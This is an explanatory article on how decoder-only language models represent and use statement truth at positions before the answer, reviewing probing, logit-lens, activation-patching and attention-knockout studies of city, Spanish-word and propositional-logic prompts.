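# Whether the tokens before the answer carry computation that a language model uses in true/false decisions

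## Token positions, causal attention and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most such models today are decoder-only transformers, which generate a reply one token at a time and in which the computation at each token can draw on the tokens before it. If a user asks such a model for a one-word judgment of whether a statement is true, the model produces its answer at the end of the input. By then, the network has run the same operations on every earlier token, including punctuation. Some of that earlier computation may already have settled the question, or the question may be settled entirely at the last step. Finding out which requires knowing what information the architecture allows one token to pass to another, and what kind of measurement would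 show that the model relies on it.

The prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" is convenient to follow through the network. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave it to models in Meta's LLaMA-2 family, after two solved examples of the same form, one ending in TRUE and one in FALSE.

### The grid of positions and layers

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens*. Suppose that every word and punctuation mark in the prompt here is one token. The prompt then has twelve positions, with "Chicago" at position 4, "Canada" at 7, the full stop at 8, the second "is" at 11 and the colon at 12. The colon is the answer position, because the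 final vector there determines the first token of the answer. Positions 9 to 11, "This statement is", form the prompt suffix.

Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then updates that vector step by step. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^\ell$, which many papers call the residual stream state. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, slightly adapted, a layer does this:

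$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $m_i^\ell$ comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The term $a_i^\ell$ comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. The computation is therefore a grid with one column per position and one row per layer, and only attention connects the columns.

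Attention works through several heads in parallel. From the states that the previous layer left behind, each head computes a query $q_r$ for the position that is reading, and a key $k_c$ and a value $v_c$ for each position it might read. The weight that position $r$ gives to position $c$ is

$$\alpha_{rc} = \frac{\exp\left(q_r \cdot k_c/\sqrt{d_h} + M_{rc}\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(q_r \cdot k_{c'}/\sqrt{d_h} + M_{rc'}\right)}, \qquad M_{rc} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le r \\ -\infty & \text{if } c > r \end{cases}$$

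where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then passes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_c \alpha_{rc} v_c$, on to position $r$. $M$ is the causal mask. Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, every later position gets a weight of exactly zero, in every head and every layer, so no roundabout route leads from a later token to an earlier one.

| Position | Token | Can read | Cannot read |
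|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Chicago | "The city of Chicago" | "is in Canada" and all that follows |
| 8 | full stop | the whole statement | "This statement is:" |
| 11 | second "is" | the statement and "This statement is" | the colon |
| 12 | colon | the whole prompt | the answer, which does not exist yet |

At "Chicago" the model can retrieve facts about the city, including its country, but it has nothing to compare them with until it reaches "Canada". The statement is first complete at the full stop. Nothing in the statement itself indicates that a question about its truth will follow. Marks and Tegmark's prompt indicates this with two solved examples, which the model can use at the full stop because they come before the statement.

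### What a later position can read, and when

The causal mask prevents position 8 from attending to later positions, but comparing "Chicago" with "Canada" doesn't require them. Suppose the model has completed that comparison at the full stop by layer 10. Layer 11 then computes a key and a value from the state $h_8^{10}$, and positions 9 to 12 can all attend to it. The colon could receive the result directly, or a suffix token could receive it first and pass it to the colon a layer later.

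While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in the KV cache, so each new token requires only one new column of the grid. Position 12 still cannot start from the finished results of position 8, even though they are already in memory. Layer 11 at the colon, for example, can read only what layer 10 produced at earlier positions, even if higher layers have already run there. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, traces this restriction to training, where the model processes all positions of a text at once, layer by layer. Results read from later layers are therefore richer, because more computation went into them, but fewer layers remain to process them further.

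This becomes a hard limit at the last layer. In a model with 40 layers, a truth value that is ready at the full stop after layer 39 can still reach the colon in layer 40, where one MLP step remains. If it is ready only after layer 40, no layer is left to read it. The final state at the full stop is used only to predict the next token, and that prediction is discarded because the prompt already supplies "This". Routing information through position 8 doesn't increase serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, because the route still passes through only 40 layers. Extra positions only provide room for parallel work. A token that the model generates does re-enter at the first layer, which is how chain of thought, reasoning written out before the answer, allows longer chains.

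A model can learn to compute information at a full stop that it uses later at a colon, because the training loss adds up the prediction errors at all positions. A weight change that makes the state at position 8 more useful to position 12 can lower the loss by reducing the error at position 12. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which such useful states arise. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is irrelevant to the current prediction but useful for later ones. With breadcrumbs, the features that help with the current prediction also help with later ones.

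To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by blocking the training signal from later errors to earlier positions. Their artificial task gives each position a random number $x_n$ and a random switch. When the switch is on, the target is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding positions. An efficient two-layer solution computes the sine of each position's own number in layer 1, whether or not a later position will use it, and adds the sines from the ten preceding positions in layer 2. Probes found this pattern in the normally trained model. With the switch always on, that model had a normalised loss of 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, as bad as always answering zero.

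On ordinary text, by contrast, models the size of GPT-2 lost little through myopic training, though pre-caching grew with scale and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) likewise reports that in Google's Gemma 2, features that serve the immediate prediction contributed more to predicting tokens further ahead than pre-cached features did. Either kind of feature could support the verdict on Chicago, since attention from the colon can read both. But the model doesn't need the statement's truth value to predict that "This" follows the full stop, so one cannot assume that it computes the truth value there.

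### Decodable, used, helpful

People often confuse three claims about position 8. The truth of the statement is *decodable* there if someone can read it from the hidden state. The model *uses* that state if its answer depends on it. The position is *helpful* if the model answers more accurately with it than without it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear case in which information could be decoded from a position but the model did not use it there. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in an image. The model has one position for each image patch and an extra one, the CLS token, from which it takes its answer. The CLS token therefore corresponds roughly to the colon. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the total count from a patch that contained a shape, with over 90% accuracy. But when they replaced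 that patch's state with one from an image with a different count, the prediction did not change. They tentatively suggest that attention had by then stopped carrying information from the patches to the CLS token. Vision transformers have no causal mask, but as in language models, each layer reads only what the layer below has produced, so information that appears at another position too late cannot affect the answer.

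The CLS token showed a second mismatch, which matters for any claim about when the answer is settled at a given position. By the middle layers, the count could be decoded from the token's state with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that state changed the prediction only in the final layers. Before then, attention could apparently still overwrite it. In the middle layers, replacing the patch states did flip the predicted count, although the classifier decoded the count from them poorly.

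A model can also use a token position without becoming more accurate because of it. Suppose attention carries the truth value from the full stop to the colon. If the prompt had no full stop, the model might compute the same answer at the colon directly from "Chicago" and "Canada", and the full stop would then have added nothing. Showing that a position helps requires comparing accuracy with and without it.

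### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, that researchers train on states from many statements whose truth they know. If it succeeds on new statements, the states contain accessible information that correlates with truth. That information may be trivial, since a probe can memorise word identities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual remedy, control tasks that give words random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. The causal mask offers another check. If a probe at "Chicago" reliably predicts truth, the dataset is flawed, because the hidden state there cannot depend on the later word "Canada". Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth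 probe at the last prompt token of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer falsely, and split the hidden state into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's choice between True and False flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

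The logit lens needs no training. It takes an intermediate hidden state and applies the model's output layer to it, as if all remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h^\ell]\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final state into a score for every token. If "FALSE" outranks "TRUE" at the colon in layer 20, the state already leans towards that answer in the model's own output format. Later layers may still reverse it, as Lincroft and colleagues caution. A blank result means less. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens works poorly on several model families, and that in BLOOM and OPT-125M its top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token. It also favours some words over others regardless of the text, so a lean towards "FALSE"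 means little until one has seen what the lens gives for true statements. Their tuned lens corrects for much of this with a small trained adjustment per layer. At the full stop there is a further difficulty: the output format there concerns the next token, "This", and a truth value meant for later use need not look like the word "FALSE" at all.

Activation patching changes a hidden state and measures the effect on the answer. Researchers first run the model on a second prompt, here with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" so that the statement is true, and save the hidden states. They then run the original prompt, replace one state with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the answer moves from FALSE to TRUE. Marks and Tegmark did this for every position and layer, and the full stop was among the positions where patching shifted the answer. A shift shows that the answer depends on something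 that differs between the two states. At position 4 in an early layer, that difference may be only the name of the city. Patching cannot change the answer at positions before the city name, where the states are identical in both runs, or in the top layer at any position except the last.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the copy matters. Copying a Toronto state into the Chicago run tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer FALSE, while copying a Chicago state into the Toronto run tests whether that state is enough to produce FALSE. If both the full stop and "statement" carry the truth value and either is enough, replacing either one alone in the Chicago run changes nothing, and an experimenter who runs only these tests will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Some models also contain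 backup heads that partly compensate when an intervention disables the usual ones. The choice of measure and of altered prompt can also change the results, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

Attention knockout cuts connections between positions without editing the states directly. Geva and colleagues set the mask entry $M_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ for chosen pairs of positions in a band of neighbouring layers, so that the causal mask also blocks positions the model could normally read. On prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J had completed correctly, they cut the last position off from the name of the subject. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Such a drop shows that information needed for the answer passes directly along those connections at those layers, but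 not what the information is. Because the remaining attention weights must still add up to one, any cut also increases the weights on the other positions, so it helps to compare the result with cutting a random connection. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) made this comparison in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using tiny two-layer models that match brackets. Cutting the connection to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random connection.

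When a knockout has no effect, the information may have taken another route. In an experiment on vision-language models, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports that 99.7% of answers survived when only the colon was blocked from attending to a crucial earlier token, 90.6% when only the tokens in between were blocked, and 25.3% when both were. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports that such indirect routes arise when attention in the early layers copies the content of a question into the punctuation and suffix tokens after it, where the last position can read it. A knockout can also miss a dependence if it is applied only in late layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that erasing the cached keys and values of a trigger phrase in the late layers alone had no effect, because the model had already read them in earlier layers. So if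 blocking the colon's attention to "Chicago" and "Canada" in the Chicago prompt leaves the answer at FALSE, the full stop or the suffix may have carried the comparison forward, and a second experiment has to block those routes as well.

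## Patching a true/false prompt about cities

Marks and Tegmark ran their patching experiment on the Chicago prompt and its true counterpart about Toronto. Both prompts begin with the same two solved examples, one saying that Tokyo is in Japan, labeled TRUE, and one saying that Hanoi is in Poland, labeled FALSE. They patched states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, one position and layer at a time.

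For every run they recorded one number at the answer position:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$$

$\Delta$ is positive when the model favours TRUE and negative when it favours FALSE. Both probabilities share the same softmax denominator, so $\Delta$ is the difference between the raw scores of the two tokens, and a third token such as "True" cannot shift it by taking probability from both. However, a patch that makes both words improbable may leave $\Delta$ unchanged. If $\Delta$ rises sharply, one state from the Toronto run is enough to shift the verdict towards TRUE, even though the prompt still contains "Chicago".

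### Three groups of influential states

The patches that raised $\Delta$ fell into three groups. The first is over the name of the city. This is unsurprising, because putting the Toronto state there in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word.

Another group of states is at the answer position. Under the logit lens, their top-scoring tokens were words like "true", "True" and "TRUE". These states encode the prediction in the model's output format.

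The remaining group, labelled (b) in the paper, is relevant to whether the model computes anything at earlier positions. It covers the last token of the statement, "Canada", and the full stop, where it extends up to layer 15. Patching the full stop beyond that layer has little effect on the answer, presumably because later positions have already received the relevant information, and the colon still has 25 layers in which to process it. The suffix tokens "This", "statement" and "is" form no group of their own. This is consistent with information moving directly from the end of the statement to the colon, but the suffix tokens could also carry it jointly, so that patching any one of them alone changes $\Delta$ little.

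The smaller LLaMA-2-7B showed the same concentration at the closing punctuation, and earlier work on sentiment had found it too. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the family, showed it for statements about cities but not for statements about what Spanish words mean. So even models in the same family do not always store the information at the full stop.

### Truth, or only the name of the city?

A patch copies every difference between two states. In the Toronto run, the full stop may hold a finished result, "true", or only "Toronto", which attention has carried over from position 4. In the second case, the comparison with "Canada" would happen at the colon. Both accounts predict that $\Delta$ rises. Trying more cities doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict that a full-stop state from a Vancouver run will raise $\Delta$ and that one from a Boston run won't. At this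 stage Marks and Tegmark offer the first account only as a hypothesis, based on the group's location at the end of the statement.

Their next experiment replaces the copied state with a vector that belongs to no particular city. They collected hidden states at the full stop for many statements and subtracted the average for the false ones from the average for the true ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

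The cities dataset contains each city twice, once with its own country and once with a wrong one. The wrong countries were drawn in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. City and country names therefore largely cancel when the mean activation for false statements is subtracted from the mean for true ones. A probe that uses the resulting direction, $\theta$, is called a mass-mean probe. Probes trained by logistic regression, included for comparison, use the direction that best separates the two classes. This direction can differ from $\theta$ because it tilts away from any other feature that overlaps with truth.

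They scaled each direction so that adding it once turns the average false statement into the average true one, as the probe measures it. Then they added it to every state in group (b) and watched the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, in prompts that again begin with two solved examples. The size of the effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

where $PD$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, the superscript distinguishes true from false statements, and the asterisk marks runs with the added vector. A value of 0 means that the vector did nothing. At 1, the model labels false statements TRUE with as much confidence as it normally has for true ones. Suppose $PD$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. An NIE of 0.85 would then lift the false statements from −0.6 to 0.59. For the opposite change, from true to false, they subtracted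 the vector and adapted the formula. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
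| "x is larger than y" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These results show that the effect does not depend on the identity of a city. A direction learned from cities changed verdicts on Spanish words, and so did one learned from number comparisons, which mention no cities. Part of the information that later positions read at the end of the statement is therefore common to all these subjects.

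A direction can separate true from false statements almost perfectly and still miss most of the information the model uses to reach its verdict. Mass-mean and logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, the mass-mean direction learned from cities changed verdicts much more than the logistic regression direction did (0.77 against 0.13).

In the 70B model, patching found no truth-like signal stored at the full stop of Spanish statements, but adding the vector over the end of such statements still changed the verdicts. One explanation is that the later layers can respond to such a signal even where the model doesn't normally put one. Adding the vector therefore shows that the signal can change the answer, but patching evidence is also needed to argue that the model relies on one in an ordinary run.

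### Likely text and true text

The dataset in the last row of the table raises a different worry, because its texts are not factual claims and so are neither true nor false. Marks and Tegmark made it from text that the older LLaMA-13B had generated freely, ending each piece with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The mass-mean direction from this dataset still switched the 13B model's verdicts from false to true with an NIE of 0.70, close to the 0.77 for cities.

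The choice of test statements probably explains much of this. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text is 0.95 for the Spanish statements and 0.85 for the cities statements. On these datasets, a vector that made a statement look more probable would have nearly the same effect as one that made it look true.

In negated statements, the more probable text tends to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and probability correlate at −0.63 for negated statements about cities and at −0.89 for negated Spanish ones. Probes trained on likely text did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability run in opposite directions. If the truth probes were only detecting likely text, the two kinds of probe should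 have done equally well on every set. Truth probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did better on negated Spanish statements than those trained on the city statements alone.

So something in the hidden states tracks truth and not just likelihood. But this is evidence about what can be decoded from those states. Marks and Tegmark ran the intervention only on affirmative Spanish statements, so we don't know whether the model's answer depends on the truth part of the signal or the likelihood part. Running the same intervention on negated Spanish statements would show which, because the two parts should push the answer in opposite directions there.

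### What negation does to the direction

In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between affirmative and negated statements, and the difference depends on the layer. In early layers the two directions are opposite, so a probe trained on affirmative statements such as "Toronto is in Canada" would call "Toronto is not in Canada" true. By layer 12 the directions are roughly at right angles, and in later layers they align.

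Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, such as that between "Toronto" and "Canada". This association matches truth in affirmative statements and is the reverse of truth in negated ones. A similar reversal occurs in the 13B model, where true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A feature for whether the first number is bigger would produce this reversal. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separate in a common direction.

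Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the reversal across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means a perfectly inverted ranking. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored almost perfectly on such statements from layer 8 onward, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

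Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lies along a direction that flips with "not" and how much lies along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for the direction that flips and 0.09 for the other. Both were about 0.33 at layer 12, and by layer 16 the direction that doesn't flip dominated. Earlier work had looked at layer 12 alone and concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues think that result reflects a layer partway through the transition from one direction to the other.

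In LLaMA-2-13B, patches at the full stop lost their influence after layer 15. Only three layers earlier, the directions separating true from false in affirmative and negated statements were still at right angles. This timing affects how much computation may be left for the colon. To answer FALSE to the affirmative statement about Chicago, the model would need only a signal for weak association at the colon, but for a negated statement it might have to read the association and the "not" separately and combine them there. None of these studies patched negated prompts to test this.

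### Statements without a question

The two solved examples allow the model to predict at the full stop that a true/false answer will follow. What it stores there might depend on this cue, and it might not store the same kind of information in ordinary text without such examples.

Marks and Tegmark's visualisations are evidence against this. They gave the model bare statements, without examples or a question, and took the state at the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13B model. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, without using labels. True and false statements separated in the top two directions in both the 13B and 70B models. The separation emerged rapidly in the early-middle layers, and in later layers for conjunctions of two statements than for simple ones. Their datasets hold topic and sentence form nearly constant, so there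 were few other large sources of variation. Still, the models had computed something that tracks truth by the full stop, even though the input contained no question.

The visualisations show only that the information can be decoded without a cue. They cannot show that the model uses it, because without a question there is no verdict to patch. But the intervention's directions also came from bare statements, and they changed verdicts in prompts with solved examples. So at least part of the information the model uses at the colon in the cued prompt resembles what it computes at the full stop without a cue. These results don't show how much the cue adds.

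Poulis and colleagues compared a bare statement with one inside the frame "Is the following correct? … Answer:". Probes from the two conditions pointed in largely unrelated directions, while probes from differently worded instructions closely resembled each other. With the instruction, probes trained on arithmetic also sorted simple factual statements as true or false almost perfectly, but they mostly failed without it. The probes always read the final token, which is the full stop in the bare condition and the colon after "Answer" in the other, so these results don't establish that the instruction changes what the full stop stores. Poulis and colleagues tested two control templates to check that the extra tokens were not responsible, but testing the effect on the full stop directly would still require probing the same full stop with and without an instruction before it.

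They justify choosing the final token by saying that causal attention ensures it has aggregated information from the whole input. Causal attention allows this but doesn't ensure it, and their harder tasks show that the final token may hold little of that information. For a statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on the same task reached an AUROC of only about 0.75, against nearly 1 when the list had two cities. The score dropped as soon as the list grew to three cities, which require actual counting, while a model can handle two by checking each one. Arithmetic showed a similar decline, with a probe trained on equations with two operations scoring about 0.65 on equations with three. Even for one operation, truth became readable much later in the network than for simple facts, and when a result appears late at the full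 stop, few layers remain for the colon to use it.

So the evidence from linear probes that truth is stored at the end of a statement applies to facts the model can look up. The results on harder tasks could mean either that the model finishes the computation at the colon or that it doesn't work out the answer at all. Poulis and colleagues leave the relation between these directions and the model's own performance to future work.

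### Probe scores at the wrong token

Most truth probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark, learn from a single position, on the assumption that the signal is at the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) question that assumption in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They examined 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They added a calibration step to the mean-difference probe that lets it abstain when a score falls outside the range typical of true and false statements. Then they applied the probe to every token of a sentence in turn.

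At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the probe gave confident scores to tokens that come before any claim, such as "the", "city" and "of". These scores cannot reflect truth, since the country that makes the statement true or false comes later. In another example, a question followed a false statement. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the probe gave a score of 0.39 at the full stop, correctly classifying the statement as false, but 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text. The probe also scored parts of a sentence that makes no factual claim.

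These failures are a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect lies by running a truth probe over a text. They are weaker evidence against the claim about the full stop, because the probe learned its direction and threshold from states at the last token. States at "of" come from a different population, so the same threshold may not separate true from false there.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested the probe at its proper position on statements about invented cities and countries, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The model cannot have learned anything about these places, so the probe ought to abstain. Instead, it classified most of the statements as true or false with high confidence. The direction must therefore respond to something besides stored knowledge of the fact. Whether this counts against the direction depends on what it is used for. A model that has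 to answer TRUE or FALSE must choose an answer for Staakess too, and a lean toward true or false at the full stop may determine which one it gives.

Their own probe learns from all tokens of a statement and has separate directions for true, false and neither. Its scores stay low until the country name and rise there. The training procedure partly guarantees this, because it accepts only tokens from the country name onwards as carriers of the signal. A comparison with another three-class probe, which learns from the last token alone, is more informative. The two performed about equally well on the last token, but the single-token probe did worse on whole sentences and generalized less well to datasets it hadn't been trained on. So the truth signal is present at the end of the statement, but also in earlier tokens.

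An informal blog post, *Try training token-level probes*, suggests that the signal of a mismatch begins at the word that makes an answer false. Its author used about 100 short answers to factual questions and had another model mark the exact words that made an answer false, such as "London" in a sentence about the capital of France. A probe trained on these labels at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B responded mostly to the wrong word. Probes trained on the last token, or on the average of all tokens, gave diffuse scores across the whole answer. The dataset is tiny, and the new probe did not immediately generalize to other kinds of sentence. The author also left full stops out of the data, so the test cannot show whether a probe could still detect the mismatch one token later.

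This agrees with the patching result, in which "Canada" and the full stop belonged to the same group. The model can make the comparison as soon as it has processed the last word. Probing at the full stop has a practical advantage, because its token is the same in every statement. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the states at the last word instead, statements sometimes clustered by that word. For example, all the statements ending in "China" appeared together, whether true or false.

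Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether their directions influence the model. The mean-difference direction had the weakest effect of the four, 0.155 against 0.439 for their own. To measure this, they altered the state just before the country name and checked whether the right country became more probable than a random one, relative to the noise in the data. The 0.155 is not comparable with the 0.85 that Marks and Tegmark report, because that figure measures the direction's effect on the model's judgment of a fact already stated, rather than on how the model completes a fact.

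### How a truth direction can arise in training

As the first section explained, a model doesn't need the truth of a statement to predict the word that follows the full stop. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, proposes that training produces a truth signal at the full stop because false statements tend to appear together. A page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than others to claim that the earth is flat, so a model that has registered the first falsehood can better predict the second. In a corpus of news articles with factuality labels, 2.09% of the events with a definite label were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent.

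They reduced the situation to sequences of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, in which $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ their attributes. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. At the second subject $x'$, the model has to predict $y'$. If it can tell from the first pair whether the sequence is a true one, it knows whether to trust its memory. With many possible attributes, the average gain in prediction loss approaches

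$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

which is greatest when half of the sequences are true. At $\rho = 0.99$ it comes to only about 0.08 bits per sequence.

The simplest network that captures this gain has a single attention layer, which averages over the tokens so far. In place of each token, the layer adds a transformed version to the hidden state. Write $e$ for a token's input vector and $u$ for the output vector that raises its probability. Also write $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ for the subject to which $y$ belongs. Leaving out the strengths of the individual terms, a subject and its attribute together then contribute

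$$\zeta(x,y) = -e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y$$

Suppose in this small world Toronto belongs to Canada and Chicago to the United States, with one city per country. For "Toronto, Canada", the Toronto terms cancel and so do the Canada terms, which leaves nothing. For "Chicago, Canada", all four terms remain: minus Chicago, plus Toronto, plus United States, minus Canada. A false pair therefore produces a longer vector than a true one. The network then normalises the hidden state to a fixed length. This enlarges the prediction for the second attribute after a true pair, when the hidden state contains little else, and makes it more confident, but shrinks the prediction after a false pair. Normalisation also turns the difference in length into a difference in direction, and a linear probe could separate true from false only after this step.

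With $\rho = 0.99$, a one-layer network that learned all its weights first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 batches of training. The linear separation of true and false emerged abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network became less certain of the correct second attribute after a false pair. When Ravfogel and colleagues raised $\rho$ to 0.999, the separation emerged later, and when they included no false sequences, it never emerged. Small standard transformers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of short English sentences.

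The evidence is less direct for a model trained on ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, the correct completion of a factual sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average true state and the average false state at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This is consistent with the model tracking the reliability of the preceding text, but it doesn't show that the cancellation mechanism exists in Llama. Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that real models use the same mechanism and present it as one possibility among others.

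Their networks with more than one layer are the most relevant to the full stop. In some training runs, the network computed at the first attribute, $y$, whether the first pair was true, then copied the result to $x'$, much as the model may copy a result from the end of the statement to the colon in the Chicago prompt. In other runs, the network retrieved the first subject and its attribute directly at $x'$ and compared them there, leaving no linear trace of truth at $y$. Both kinds of run had the same task and the same pressure from training.

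## Tracing a propositional logic question

When a puzzle states rules about arbitrary letters, a model has to infer the truth value from the prompt, because it can't recall the answer the way it can recall which country Chicago is in. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) traced how three open models do this: Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B.

### The prompt and its first answer token

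Each prompt contains a few solved examples, four for Gemma-2-9B and six for Mistral-7B, and then a new problem with random letters, such as this one:

> Rules: K or L implies M. V implies W. Facts: K is true. L is false. V is true. Question: state the truth value of M. Answer:

The solved examples show that the answer should be a short proof, which for this question is "K is true. K or L implies M; M True." So the first token the model must produce is the letter K, not "True" or "False". If the question were about W, the correct first token would be V.

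Hong and colleagues study this token because it requires the most reasoning that isn't written out. Before writing it, the model has to find the rule whose conclusion is M, find the facts about K and L, and pick the one that is true. By the time the model writes "True", the proof is already in the text. When the models get a question about an "or" rule wrong, they always start with the wrong letter. Mistral-7B was right 96% of the time on questions like the one about W, but only 70% on questions like the one about M.

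At the full stop after "V is true", the model has enough information to infer that M and W are both true. It could work out both before the question appears, much as LLaMA-2 appears to store the truth of a statement about a city at the statement's full stop, or it could wait for the question.

### Four groups of attention heads

To find the relevant heads, Hong and colleagues ran the problem once with M in the question and once with W. They patched one head's output at a time from the W run into the M run and measured how far the model's preference moved from K to V, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. Only a few heads had a large effect, and the MLPs mostly scored below 0.1. Next they patched each head's query vector, keys and values separately. If the query vector matters, the question affects where the head reads. The head reads from the same place in both runs if only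 the values matter, but the content there differs.

| Group | Acts at | Reads | Passes on | Layers, Mistral-7B | Layers, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | M in the question | M at the end of its rule | which rule applies | 9, 12, 14 | 19, 21–23 |
| Rule-moving | final colon | M in the question | the queried letter and its rule | 13, 15 | 20, 23, 24 |
| Fact-processing | final colon | the facts | which fact to use | 14, 16 | 24–26 |
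| Decision | final colon | K in the rules and facts | K as the next token | 17, 19 | 28, 30 |

Only the rule-locating step happens mainly before the colon. At the M in the question, the rule-locating heads attend to the earlier M in "K or L implies M". One of these heads in Mistral-7B puts 93% of its attention there, not counting attention to the solved examples. The hidden state at the question's M then contains information about the rule.

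The rule-moving heads move this information to the colon. They attend to the queried letter whichever letter it is, and only patching their values changes the answer. In Gemma-2-9B they also read the two suffix tokens between M and the colon, the full stop and "Answer". The rule-locating heads largely repeat their operation at these two tokens, so the suffix holds further copies of the located rule.

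The remaining steps take place at the colon. One fact-processing head in Gemma-2-9B puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence "K is true". A decision head then puts about 80% on the letter K, at least when the model answers correctly.

### Testing the circuit

To test whether these heads are enough on their own to produce the answer, Hong and colleagues ran the M question but fixed the output of every attention head outside the circuit to its value in the W run. The table gives the resulting score difference between K and V as a fraction of the normal difference. A value of −1 means the model answers the question about W instead.

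| Heads left free to respond to M | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

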